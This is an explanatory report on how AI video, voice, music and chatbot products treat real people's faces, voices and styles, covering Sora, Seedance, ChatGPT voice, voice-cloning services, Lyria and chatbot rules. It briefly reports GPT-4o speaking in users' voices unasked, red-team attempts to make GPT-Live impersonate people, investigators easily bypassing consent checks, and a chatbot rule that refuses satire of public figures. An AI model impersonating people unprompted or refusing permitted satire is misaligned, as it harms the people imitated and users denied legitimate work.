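The system card's block on public figures has no written exception for the dead, but users could depict dead public figures from the start. They made videos of Michael Jackson performing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Other videos showed Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain.

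An OpenAI spokesperson defended these depictions to Axios on free-speech grounds. The company didn't spell out its argument, but the familiar one is that novelists, film-makers and comedians routinely portray the dead without asking their heirs, and that heirs can be poor judges of such work, as a dictator's grandchildren would be of a film about him.

The families replied that Sora's videos of their dead relatives were nothing like a biography. Zelda Williams, whose father was the actor Robin Williams, begged people to stop sending her videos of him and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". She objected to reducing someone's legacy to what "vaguely looks and sounds like them". George Carlin's daughter, Kelly Carlin-McCall, got daily emails about videos of the comedian and called the effort to fight them "overwhelming, and depressing". Their complaint has some force even if nobody is deceived.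 In a biographical film, the audience watches an actor interpret someone's life, whereas Sora made the performers themselves appear to deliver material they had never agreed to.

By 8 October, OpenAI had agreed to let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask it to stop the use of those figures' likenesses. OpenAI didn't tell Axios what counted as recent, but Martin Luther King Jr., who was killed in 1968, presumably didn't qualify.

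Users of OpenAI's Sora made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. Another video showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, which cites *The Washington Post*. King's estate complained, and on 16 October OpenAI paused all depictions of him. It also let the estates of other historical figures ask for the same treatment, whether or not the person had died recently. One video showed Malcolm X wrestling with King. Malcolm X's daughter, Ilyasah Shabazz, asked why developers weren't acting "with the same morality, conscience, and care" they would want for their own families.

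The pause stopped respectful videos along with racist ones, so a teacher could no longer use Sora to show King speaking to a modern class. Everyone else got protection only if a representative noticed the problem and asked for it, so a singer who died without heirs would have stayed available for anyone to use. *Forgiveness Before Permission* objects that this system leaves estates to scour the internet for misuse. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the actors' union's national executive director, similarly told NPR that rights holders in general could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*).

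OpenAI had only an uneven legal incentive to ask permission first, even though California's protection for public figures lasts 70 years after their death. The Public's Radio reports that Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR there might be "little legal downside" to waiting until someone complained.

OpenAI's free-speech argument is also hard to reconcile with its rule for the living. Sora blocked a video of our invented senator asleep during a vote, the kind of case where satire matters most, but allowed videos of any dead president. Fake videos of living politicians are more likely to mislead voters, since few people would think that Kennedy gave a speech last week. But a rule aimed at deception would still allow satire of the senator that no one could mistake for news.

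### Seedance 2.0 and the film stars

In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released a video generator called Seedance 2.0, and film stars again appeared in videos made without their involvement. The film-maker Ruairi Robinson used a two-line prompt to make a clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, then posted it on X. It drew 1.7 million views there, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*.

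The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, condemned Seedance within two days. SAG-AFTRA said Seedance disregarded "basic principles of consent", and Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter about a "pirated library" of its characters, Variety India reports.

The studios and the union had different grievances. The Association responded to the fight clip by alleging copyright infringement, but no studio owns the copyright in Tom Cruise's face. An expert quoted by Information Age thought such videos were perhaps too short to infringe a film's plot, though they might infringe the copyright in characters like Spider-Man. The problem with the fight clip is mostly its use of likeness, so the union's objection fits it better. Six studios also demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material. Even if ByteDance agreed, Cruise might gain little,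 because a model could learn his face from interviews and press photographs that the studios don't own.

ByteDance promised stronger safeguards that month, according to The Standard's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*. It added some when it brought the model to CapCut, its video editor. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that the dispute with the studios was unresolved and that it was unclear whether the safeguards applied outside CapCut. Safeguards in CapCut don't help Cruise much if people can use the same model without them elsewhere.

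The Sora and Seedance episodes differed in more than how fast Hollywood reacted, which TheWrap thought was the only difference. OpenAI had publicly committed to an opt-in rule for living people, so Cranston could ask the company to follow its own rule, and within three weeks he had an apology and a joint statement. The union's case against ByteDance rested on law, ethics and industry standards, which are harder to enforce against a company that hasn't accepted them.

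### What became of Sora's rules

On 24 March 2026, a day after publishing updated safety rules for Sora, OpenAI announced that it was closing the product. It shut down the website and app on 26 April and scheduled outside developers' access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI seems to have closed Sora more because of cost than because of deepfakes. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Sora was unprofitable and used a lot of computing power, and that OpenAI wouldn't offer video generation in ChatGPT either.

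Sora may come back under another company. In October 2026, OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 of a report by The Information. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The two sides hadn't decided whether the start-up would receive Sora's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

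That detail matters to performers because Sora's cameo settings and many of its checks were part of the product built around the model. A company that received only the model's weights would have to rebuild those settings and checks. The company might decide that professional film-makers don't need a consent system like the one Sora gave the public, because they already sign contracts with actors.

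Google's approach to consent is narrower than Sora's was. Its current video model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, makes clips of up to 15 seconds (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). Google Vids, a video editor that uses the Omni models, lets people create an avatar of themselves from a selfie and a short voice recording. Google restricts these avatars to the account holder's own likeness (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*).

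Under that rule, Farrant could make a video of herself, but she couldn't lend her avatar to fans as she could have on Sora. She would have no permissions to manage, and no follower could use her avatar to sell toothpaste. But a director couldn't make an avatar of an actor, even with the actor's consent. The rule also covers only avatars. If a user types an actor's name, other safeguards have to handle it, such as the celebrity filter that Google's cloud service applies to its Veo video model.

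### Where acting style ends

All these rules concern a performer's face and voice, but actors are also known for how they move, pause and react. Chaley Rose, an actress from the series *Nashville*, described two worries to NPR. One was that people could borrow actors' "vulnerability and our art" to teach invented characters how to perform. The other was that her image might appear without her permission, or without her "having control over the performance". Sora's opt-in rule covered the use of her image but not the borrowing of actors' craft. Someone with a cameo could set limits on what it did, but the software still generated the performance.

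Charlie Chaplin is an example of a performer whose style can be copied without his likeness. As the Tramp, he wore a toothbrush moustache and a bowler hat, carried a cane, and walked with his feet turned out. Off screen he had no moustache, and many people who would recognize the Tramp instantly might not recognize Chaplin. A video of a tall woman with the hat, the cane and the walk borrows his role and acting style but not his likeness, while a video of a clean-shaven Chaplin reading a weather forecast uses his likeness and almost none of his acting.

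It is harder to classify a video of a small man in the full costume, so far away that his face is a blur. Viewers would still take him for Chaplin. The Midler and Waits cases weren't about acting, but they are relevant here. If a car's markings could identify a racing driver, a costume and a walk could identify an actor. Under the test in the Waits case, the distant figure differs from the tall woman because viewers believe they are watching Chaplin, rather than just being reminded of him.

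Actors usually don't own their famous roles. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* mentions Sora clips in which the cartoon characters Rick and Morty cook blue meth like Walt and Jesse in *Breaking Bad*. Fans will think of Cranston, who played Walt, but the clips don't use his face or voice. Any complaint about them would belong to the owners of the two shows.

A user might instead ask for Walter White without typing Cranston's name. Because the character has Cranston's face, a faithful picture of Walter White is also a picture of Cranston. At launch, OpenAI allowed characters unless their owners opted out and blocked living actors unless they opted in, so a request for a live-action character could be allowed under the first rule and blocked under the second. Some of the Cranston videos may have come about this way, though OpenAI hasn't said so. The sensible solution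 is to require both permissions, since the studio can license the character, but Cranston agreed only to play Walt in a television series, not to appear in strangers' videos.

A generator could avoid the conflict by giving Walter White a stranger's face, but someone would have to decide how different the face must be. The expert quoted by Information Age said of the Pitt and Cruise fight that "it's not perfect but it's recognisable". Recognition is a better threshold than accuracy, because viewers can still recognise Tom Cruise when the likeness is slightly wrong. But recognition also depends on the audience, and a stage actor known in one city could appear in a video without any reviewer at ByteDance or Google noticing.

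From launch, Sora did block music that imitated living artists, so it should have refused a ballad in Farrant's style. OpenAI announced no such rule for acting, and a user could ask for an invented detective who pauses and mumbles like a particular living actor. A practical reason to treat the two differently is that a song in Farrant's style may well come out in her voice, just as some of Udio's Radiohead imitations came out in the singer's voice, while an invented detective can borrow an actor's pauses and still have his own face and voice.

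## How do speech and music generators treat real voices?

A company that makes a talking chatbot can avoid most disputes over voices by offering only a few, all recorded by actors it has paid. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT. Companies that sell voice cloning can't do this, because their customers want to copy a particular voice, so they need a way to check whether its owner agreed. Music generators create a new singing voice for almost every song, so nobody has approved the voice in advance.

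### Keeping ChatGPT to its own voices

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule headed "Always use the preset voice". A model that can speak may use only the voice that the user or app builder has selected. It may vary its tone, pace and vocabulary, as long as a human speaker could do the same. Only OpenAI can override the rule. The rule isn't mentioned in the August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

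The rule comes close to allowing style while forbidding likeness. A user can have ChatGPT read the invented senator's speech angrily or in a regional accent, and one of OpenAI's examples has the model talking like an old lady. The voice should still be recognisable as ChatGPT's, just as an audiobook narrator's voice remains recognisable across several characters. But the celebrity impersonators described earlier show how well people can imitate others with their own voices, so a model that stuck to its preset voice might still manage a passable imitation of a senator.

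OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in testing, the model occasionally began speaking in the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in which the correct reply was always in the preset voice of a selected actor. It then added a classifier, a separate program that compares the model's speech with that voice as the model talks and cuts it off if the two don't match.

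In OpenAI's tests on English conversations, the classifier caught every sample in a wrong voice (a recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96, so about four in every hundred samples it flagged were in the right voice. Precision in other languages was 0.95, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was ending some of those conversations unnecessarily. The test samples included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and a mixture of human speakers. The perfect recall applies only to "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, a phrase OpenAI doesn't define, so an impression that stays within the preset voice's range may not count as a deviation.

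This kind of check has a big advantage over a celebrity filter because it only has to recognise OpenAI's own voices. Nobody has to list famous people or collect recordings of them, and a stage actor known in one city gets the same protection as a film star. The check also avoids a conflict with privacy. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and the released model refused in 98% of the cases where it should have, up from 83% in an early version. A filter that blocked Odile Farrant's voice by recognising it would need much the same ability that OpenAI didn't want its chatbot to use.

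For the first limited release of this voice mode, OpenAI also told the model not to sing and built filters to block output containing music. These restrictions ruled out ordinary singing, such as lullabies, as well as ballads in Farrant's voice.

ChatGPT's voice feature now runs on the GPT-Live models, which can listen and talk at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), from July, describes nine voices and mentions safeguards against imitating a real person, but doesn't specify them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) adds that testers tried to make the models impersonate people without the surrounding filters, and that the models already complied with OpenAI's policy in areas including voice cloning and impersonation. That sounds like an improvement on 2024, when the model sometimes copied users' voices by accident. The size of the improvement is unclear because OpenAI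 doesn't report how many attempts the testers made and gives no precision or recall for voice matching this time.

### The dispute over Sky

A preset voice can sound like somebody famous, and a program that checks whether the model is using the right voice won't detect the resemblance. Sky, one of ChatGPT's five original voices, reminded many people of Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*.

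According to Fortune (2024), Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had approached her in September 2023 about lending her voice to ChatGPT, and that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her own. Altman had also given people a reason to connect the two voices when he responded to the May 2024 demonstration of GPT-4o by posting the single word "her" on social media. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May.

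OpenAI maintains that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, is a different professional actress from Scarlett Johansson, using her natural speaking voice. Its defence relies on having cast and recorded its first five voices before Altman approached Johansson. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team narrowed these to 14 actors, and OpenAI picked five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September, and she declined a week later. He asked her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the company introduced GPT-4o.

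The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* largely supports this. The casting flier was for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. The actress's agent told the newspaper that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. Neither source is disinterested, since OpenAI supplied the documents and the agent represents the actress. Better evidence comes from short clips of the actress's first voice test, which the Post reviewed. Her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If so, OpenAI had no need to clone Johansson's voice.

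NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) describes a comparison that a speech lab at Arizona State University made at NPR's request. The lab used several AI models to compare ChatGPT's Sky voice with the voices of about 600 professional actresses, and found Johansson's closer to Sky than 98% of the others. The remaining 2% is about a dozen actresses. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer to Sky than Johansson was, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024), and the lab concluded that Johansson and Sky were similar but probably not identical.

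Few people seem to have heard Sky and thought of Keri Russell, probably because people who heard the GPT-4o demonstration had good reason to expect Johansson. She had played a talking computer in *Her*, and Altman had posted the film's title. Expectation affects recognition, as the defence argued in the Waits case.

OpenAI says that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". If its account is true, Sky complies with that principle however much it sounds like Johansson, because OpenAI wasn't trying to mimic anyone. But Mitch Glazier, the head of the American record industry's trade association, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case, and compared it to Bette Midler's. In Midler's case, however, Ford's agency had asked for an imitation, whereas OpenAI apparently gave Sky's actress no such direction. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer,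 thought that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson would count against OpenAI, and that a jury would probably have to assess whether people could identify the voice as hers.

Sky's actress also had a stake in the dispute. She said in a statement that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that nobody who knew her well had ever compared her to Johansson. OpenAI had promised to pay its actors for as long as it used their voices, so the withdrawal may have cost her money. If resemblance alone were enough for a complaint, a famous actress could keep actresses who sound like her out of this kind of work. Judge Oetken had the same worry about actors who happen to sound like Paul Lehrman.

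A rule based on intent protects the actress who voiced Sky, but it is too narrow if it considers only the company's intent when casting her. A company can hire someone innocently, notice later that she sounds like a star, and then encourage the public to notice. On the evidence so far, Johansson has a stronger complaint about how Altman promoted the product in May 2024 than about whom OpenAI hired in 2023.

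### What counts as proof of consent

ChatGPT users can choose from nine voices, but businesses that build on OpenAI's models can create their own. An OpenAI developer guide describes two ways to do this, with very different safeguards.

OpenAI lets a business copy a voice from a recording only if it has approved the business as an eligible customer. The business must upload two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed statement giving OpenAI consent to model their voice. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice". OpenAI provides the statement in 16 languages and rejects any departure from the script. The second recording is a sample of up to a minute for the model to copy. If the speakers don't match, OpenAI refuses to create the voice.

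The sentence stops someone who has only old interviews with the senator, since the senator is unlikely to have said those words on television. But the check only establishes that the same person made both recordings, not who that person is. Stephen Carter, the Tom Waits imitator, could presumably have read the sentence and the sample in the same growl. He could even have argued that he was telling the truth, since the voice was his own. OpenAI's ban on impersonation would still apply to what he did with the voice, but somebody would have to recognise it as Waits's.

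The recorded sentence that OpenAI checks is also a limited form of consent, because it omits what the voice will say, who will use it, for how long and for what pay. It would therefore fall short of New York's rule for fashion models. A separate contract between the business and the speaker might cover these terms.

A consent check that requires reading a script aloud excludes people who can't speak, including the dead and some of the living people with the best reasons to want a synthetic voice. It might have shut out Randy Travis after his stroke.

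The second method needs no recording or consent. Any business with access to OpenAI's programming interface can describe a voice's pitch, accent, texture and pace, and the software will generate it. OpenAI tells customers to describe these qualities and not to ask for an imitation of "a named person, public figure, or fictional character". A customer who couldn't ask for Farrant could therefore still ask for a low, breathy woman's voice. That should probably be allowed, because the description fits a great many women.

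If the result did sound like Farrant, it could be hard to say who was at fault. OpenAI warns that these voices "aren’t guaranteed to be unique", but its guide doesn't mention comparing them with real people's voices. In the Sky dispute, OpenAI could at least point to an actress and recordings of her natural voice, which it couldn't do for a voice made from a description.

### Six cloning products

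OpenAI restricts voice cloning to selected customers, but anyone can sign up for many other services. In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with each product, to see what the company would ask for first.

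Four of the six companies (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) required users only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Lovo is the company that Lehrman is suing. Resemble AI required users to make a recording on the spot, but NBC Miami reports that the investigators easily got round this. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami calls "somewhat effective", though IT Brew reports that Consumer Reports thought people could easily bypass it too.

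Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Making users tick a box to confirm they have permission tells honest users what the rule is and makes it easier to close the account of someone who lied, but it gives the company no evidence about the person whose voice it is copying. Consumer Reports wants companies to add a technical check that the speaker has agreed, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law.

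The test used only one voice, an employee's, and the companies may have changed their checks since. It shows how little protected people who aren't famous, but not how the companies treat famous voices, which they could block separately. Consumer Reports emphasises the harm to people who aren't famous. Scammers have cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress.

Earlier evidence showed that cloning tools would also copy famous voices. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, submitted real clips of politicians to six popular cloning tools, four of which Consumer Reports later tested. The tools produced election falsehoods in the politicians' voices, according to Value The Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies*. While OpenAI was denying that it had copied Johansson's voice, software engineer Peter Marreck cloned it with ElevenLabs, a commercial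 product, so that listeners could compare it with Sky. IT Brew published the audio.

A company that relies on a tick-box check also creates a problem for other companies. Spoken consent is useful only while speech is hard to fake, so a careful company's safeguard gets weaker as clones from less careful companies improve. No single company can fix this, which is a good argument for a common legal standard.

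### Google's "broad creative inspiration"

In February 2026, Google added its music generator Lyria 3 to the Gemini app, where people could describe a song and get a 30-second track with vocals and lyrics. If a user named an artist in the description, the system would treat the name as "broad creative inspiration" and avoid direct mimicry, according to AI Magazine (2026). The Batch's *Gemini's Music Generator* describes the intended result as music in a similar style that doesn't replicate the artist's "voice or sound".

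The promise about the voice makes sense, but the one about sound is harder to interpret, since a song that sounded nothing like Farrant's records wouldn't be in her style. Google presumably means that the track shouldn't sound like one of her recordings.

Google's policy amounts to letting users ask for Farrant's style by name but not giving them her voice. Udio didn't always keep the two separate with Radiohead, and Google hasn't explained how Lyria is supposed to. The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* mentions filters that check finished tracks against existing content, and a way for users to report infringements. Such filters should be good at catching an existing melody or recording. But a filter that looks for copied songs could miss a new song in Farrant's voice, because the song needn't match anything she has released.

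Google DeepMind's model card for *Lyria 3* (2026) doesn't mention artists' names or the imitation of voices. It lists general measures such as dataset filtering, safety filters and SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, and refers readers to the company's general policy on prohibited uses. Google tested the quality of the vocals and how closely the music followed the prompt, but the card doesn't describe a test of whether listeners could recognise a real singer. Following the prompt can conflict with avoiding a recognisable voice. If someone asks for Farrant and gets a generic ballad, the track has followed the prompt badly, and one way to follow it better is to sound more like her.

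According to the card, Google trained the model on audio with written captions, but Google doesn't say whether the captions named the artists. If they did, the model could have learned to associate "Odile Farrant" with her voice, and Google would have to suppress that association afterwards. If they didn't, her name would have little effect on what the music model itself generates.

In 2023, Google tried licensing voices through Dream Track, a YouTube experiment that let people generate songs with AI clones of artists who had agreed to take part, including Charlie Puth, T-Pain and Alec Benjamin. Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* reports that Google was adding Lyria 3 to Dream Track, and that the newer model focuses on original vocals instead of artists' likenesses. The new approach would give Farrant more privacy but remove a possible source of income.

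Building on Dream Track, a developer could also apply ChatGPT's safeguard to music by hiring a few dozen singers, letting the generator use only their voices, and checking each song against the intended singer's voice. Someone who asked for a ballad in Farrant's style would get a melody and tempo like hers, in the voice of one of the hired singers. Users would have fewer voices to choose from, and a hired singer might still sound like someone else, as Sky's actress did. But the developer wouldn't need to recognise every singer in the world.

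### Lyria 3.5 and the blocked names

Google released Lyria 3.5 on 29 July 2026, advertising "more realistic and emotionally nuanced vocals". Its February announcement had described Lyria 3 as "designed for original expression, not for mimicking existing artists". Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* points out that the July announcement had no equivalent statement. The July announcement also didn't mention SynthID.

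Google's general policy still applies to later versions of Lyria 3, because the model card covers them too. Leaving the statement about artists out of a launch post doesn't show that Google has started allowing mimicry, since launch posts are advertisements and companies omit things from them for many reasons. But Google made that statement in publicity rather than in a permanent rule, so if it did abandon the approach, artists might see only the same omission.

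Artlist, which offers Lyria 3 to its own customers, is stricter than the Gemini app. It warns that an artist's name or a song title in the prompt "will block the generation". Artlist lists this among the model's limitations, which suggests that Google imposes the block on business customers, but it could be Artlist's own filter. Either way, typing Farrant's name should produce a ballad in Gemini and nothing in Artlist, though both use Lyria 3.

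Artlist tells customers what to write in place of "Song in the style of Taylor Swift". It suggests a country-pop crossover with acoustic guitar, a catchy hook, storytelling lyrics and "bright, airy vocals". Like Nagarajan and Dong's lists of phrases, this description of style includes the voice, but a stranger could not identify Swift from it. Blocking artists' names probably makes a song less likely to come out in a particular singer's voice, though it also stops requests from people who wanted only the chord changes.

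None of these rules settles whether Google may use an artist's recordings in training. A group of independent musicians sued the company in March 2026, alleging that it had copied at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music from YouTube to train Lyria 3. Google's main argument for dismissing the case is that the musicians gave YouTube and its affiliates a broad licence when they uploaded their work. If that argument succeeds, Farrant may have permitted the training years ago by posting a music video, though it would be hard to argue that she also permitted a machine to sing in her voice.

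### Udio, Suno and the record labels

Udio's approach falls between Gemini's and Artlist's. It accepts a prompt that names an artist but replaces the name with tags. A request for Farrant's style would presumably become tags such as "piano ballad" and "breathy female vocals". The user gets a song without Udio agreeing to imitate her, though a few of the songs may have her voice anyway, as with Radiohead.

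The record labels have sued both Udio and its larger rival, Suno, for copyright infringement. Music Business Worldwide sets out how things stood at the end of July 2026. Universal and Warner had settled with Udio, which agreed to build licensed music platforms with them. Sony was still suing, and had filed a new case on 20 July that named more than 30,000 recordings. Warner had settled with Suno as well, but Universal's and Sony's cases against that company continued. (The Decoder had written in February that Universal acquired Udio, which seems to be a misdescription of the settlement.)

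These cases are about recordings, not singers' voices. A label that owns Farrant's records can license them for training, but whether it can also license her voice depends on her contract. A settlement could therefore allow a developer to train a generator on all her albums, and the generator might occasionally sing like her. To challenge that, she would have to rely on the right of publicity or her contract.

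A licensed platform could solve this by asking each singer individually, as Dream Track did, and by requesting separate permissions for training and imitation. Farrant might agree to training but refuse imitation. If she has no label, she has no one negotiating either permission for her.

### The two middle requests

The table shows how the published rules and test results apply to the two requests that developers disagree about, with the senator as the example for speech and Farrant for music.

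| Product | Style, by name | Recognisable voice, with a label | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's voice mode | Can read such a speech aloud in a preset voice | Blocks the senator's voice | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's voices from a description | Forbids naming the senator, but allows a description of vocal qualities | Forbids it, with no published check for accidental resemblance | Undated |
| OpenAI's voices from a recording | Doesn't arise, because the business supplies the recording | Requires the speaker's recorded consent | Undated |
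| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify | Doesn't arise, because the user supplies the text | Required only a ticked box or similar declaration | March 2025 |
| Descript | Doesn't arise, because the user supplies the text | Required a spoken consent statement | March 2025 |
| Lyria 3 in Gemini | Accepts Farrant's name as loose inspiration | Isn't meant to produce her voice | February 2026 |
| Lyria 3 through Artlist | Blocks her name, but accepts a description | Blocks her name and doesn't accept uploaded audio | Undated |
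| Udio | Replaces her name with tags | May produce her voice by accident | 2025 |

A label doesn't change what any of these products allow. Google's usage policy arguably permits a clearly labelled song in Farrant's voice, but Lyria isn't supposed to make one. The cloning tools required a declaration about rights or consent, regardless of what the audience would be told. On the lenient reading, OpenAI's policy allows a labelled replica, but ChatGPT's voice mode is designed never to produce one. At some companies, product rules are therefore stricter than usage policies, probably because software can check a voice or a name but not whether the user will keep the label on.

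The strictest products also block the people with the best claim to a voice. If Farrant wanted to try out a new song in her own voice, she couldn't type her name into Artlist or upload a recording there, and Gemini would use her name only as broad inspiration. The senator's office couldn't add the senator's voice to ChatGPT's nine. OpenAI's recorded-consent system would suit them both, at least for speech, if OpenAI accepted them as customers. Otherwise they would probably use one of the cloning services. In March 2025, four out of six of those would have copied the senator's voice just as readily for a stranger.

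## How do chatbots treat requests to write or speak as a real person?

When a chatbot imitates someone in writing, there is no face or voice for a filter to recognise, so the model has to decide what to do mostly from the user's words and its developer's instructions. A user might want a short story in a living novelist's style, a comic scene with a real senator in it, or a chatbot that answers questions as that senator. The story borrows only the novelist's way of writing. The scene includes invented words and actions for the senator, and the chatbot makes up new statements for as long as people ask it questions.

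Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions relevant to requests to write or speak as a real person. Both restrict copying an author's words, but neither company's rule on copying mentions style. They differ more on creative writing about real public figures, such as a senator. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid it in Anthropic's own apps, whereas OpenAI's general default is to go along with role-play and creative requests.

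### Prose in a living author's style

Our novelist, who is invented like the senator, writes dry, clipped sentences about marriages failing in seaside hotels. Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1 leave Claude free to write a new story of that kind, but not to copy the novelist's words. Anthropic tells Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. Once Claude has declined such a request, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation, though it can offer to describe or analyse the work.

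This rule makes some parodies awkward, because a comic song often keeps a line of the original so that the audience recognizes the target, and Claude would have to leave that line out. Anthropic exempts lyrics and poems first published before 1929 but doesn't mention old prose. Read literally, the rule lets Claude recite a Keats ode but not a paragraph of Jane Austen, which is probably an oversight.

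Anthropic also tells Claude not to rely on users' claims about where the words came from. The ban covers lines that someone pastes in one at a time and "describes as their own song". That closes a loophole, but Odile Farrant could truthfully describe her lyrics that way. If Claude recognised them, she might struggle to get it to repeat them in a revised draft. The rule for drawings is more generous because it explicitly allows a person's own artwork.

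OpenAI (2025) is more trusting of users in its Model Spec of 27 October. When users paste in text and ask for a translation, summary or paraphrase, the model should assume they have the right to provide it. This assumption appears in a passage about sensitive material, so it's unclear how far it applies to a chapter of someone else's novel.

OpenAI's one-sentence rule on creators requires the model to respect them, their work and their intellectual property while still trying to help. In one of its two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright, and the model declines but offers to analyse the song's themes. In the other, the model declines to bypass a newspaper's paywall. Both examples are about access to an existing work, so a new story in a novelist's style seems to be allowed.

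It matters whether that reading is right, because OpenAI has made respecting creators a "root" rule, which no user or outside company can override. If the rule barred imitating creators' style, a publisher couldn't use OpenAI's models to build an app that wrote in the style of the publisher's own authors, even with their consent.

In March 2025, OpenAI announced that its image generator would refuse requests for the style of a living artist. The October Model Spec has no equivalent sentence about novelists, and OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. A chatbot could therefore refuse to draw a foggy harbour in a living painter's style but agree to describe the same harbour in a novelist's style.

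### The senator as a character

Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1 allow creative writing about fictional characters, but the model "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures", which covers a sketch in which a real senator sleeps through a vote. It also avoids "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures", which covers a leaflet against closing a port that includes an invented quotation from a real senator.

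This rule has been unusually stable. Anthropic gave it to an older model, Haiku 4.5, and repeated it for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The instructions for Opus 5 still included it on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) has the same sentence under the same date.

The wording leaves much to the model's judgment. Anthropic doesn't define "public figure" or limit the rule to living people. A strict reading would stop Claude from helping with a novel like *War and Peace*, which has Napoleon as a character. The verb "avoids" is milder than the "does not" that Anthropic uses for lyrics, so the rule may allow such cases.

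The rule on people applies to "named" figures, which is also odd because the rule on drawings counts a clear description of Sonic as naming him. A satirist could perhaps avoid the rule on people by calling the senator "the gentleman from the port" and keeping his habits, biography and vote, and readers would still know who it was. Novelists have long disguised real people this way. The rule may therefore block a joke that openly names the senator but allow the same joke with a thin disguise.

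The rule does not cover private people, so it would not apply to a request for a humiliating story about a neighbour. Other Anthropic rules would have to protect the neighbour, who may have more to lose than a senator and lacks a press office to respond publicly.

Anthropic also instructs Opus 5 to decline only where there is a risk of serious harm, which favors writing the sketch about the sleeping senator. Anthropic adds that requests which are "merely edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable" don't meet that bar, and the sketch is playful and hardly dangerous. A specific rule normally takes priority over a general one, so Claude should probably still avoid the sketch. But Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly, and two users could reasonably get different answers.

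Claude can offer the satirist a critique of the politician instead. Opus 5 should answer such a request fully, drawing on the arguments of the politician's real critics and the politician's actual words and actions, and then add the strongest opposing arguments in a few sentences. A user who is angry about the senator's vote can therefore get a sharp attack on it, but a fair-minded critique is a poor substitute for satire.

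### Why the policy and the app can differ

Anthropic's usage policy bans impersonation by users but exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. In its own apps, Anthropic also instructs Claude to avoid creative writing about public figures. A comedian can therefore ask for a sketch about a public figure without breaking the policy, but the policy doesn't oblige Claude to write it.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it made the app stricter. One likely reason is that the policy's exemption depends on disclosure, which usually happens after the text has left the chat. Claude can label a fake speech "Parody", but anyone can remove the label. If that is the reason, the rule is broader than it needs to be, because it also covers text that is hard to mistake for news even without a label, such as a scene in which the senator loses an argument with a whale. Three plausible sentences about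 port fees, by contrast, could easily pass for a real statement.

These instructions don't carry over to the API, the interface for outside businesses, so a company that uses it to build a satire app can write its own instructions and ask for the whale scene. The usage policy still applies to what the company and its customers do with the result. The comedian might therefore get a refusal from Anthropic's app but a sketch from another company's app that runs the same model.

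Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Anthropic's app than through the API with no instructions. The tests didn't cover jokes about politicians, so they don't show how often the app refuses to write satire.

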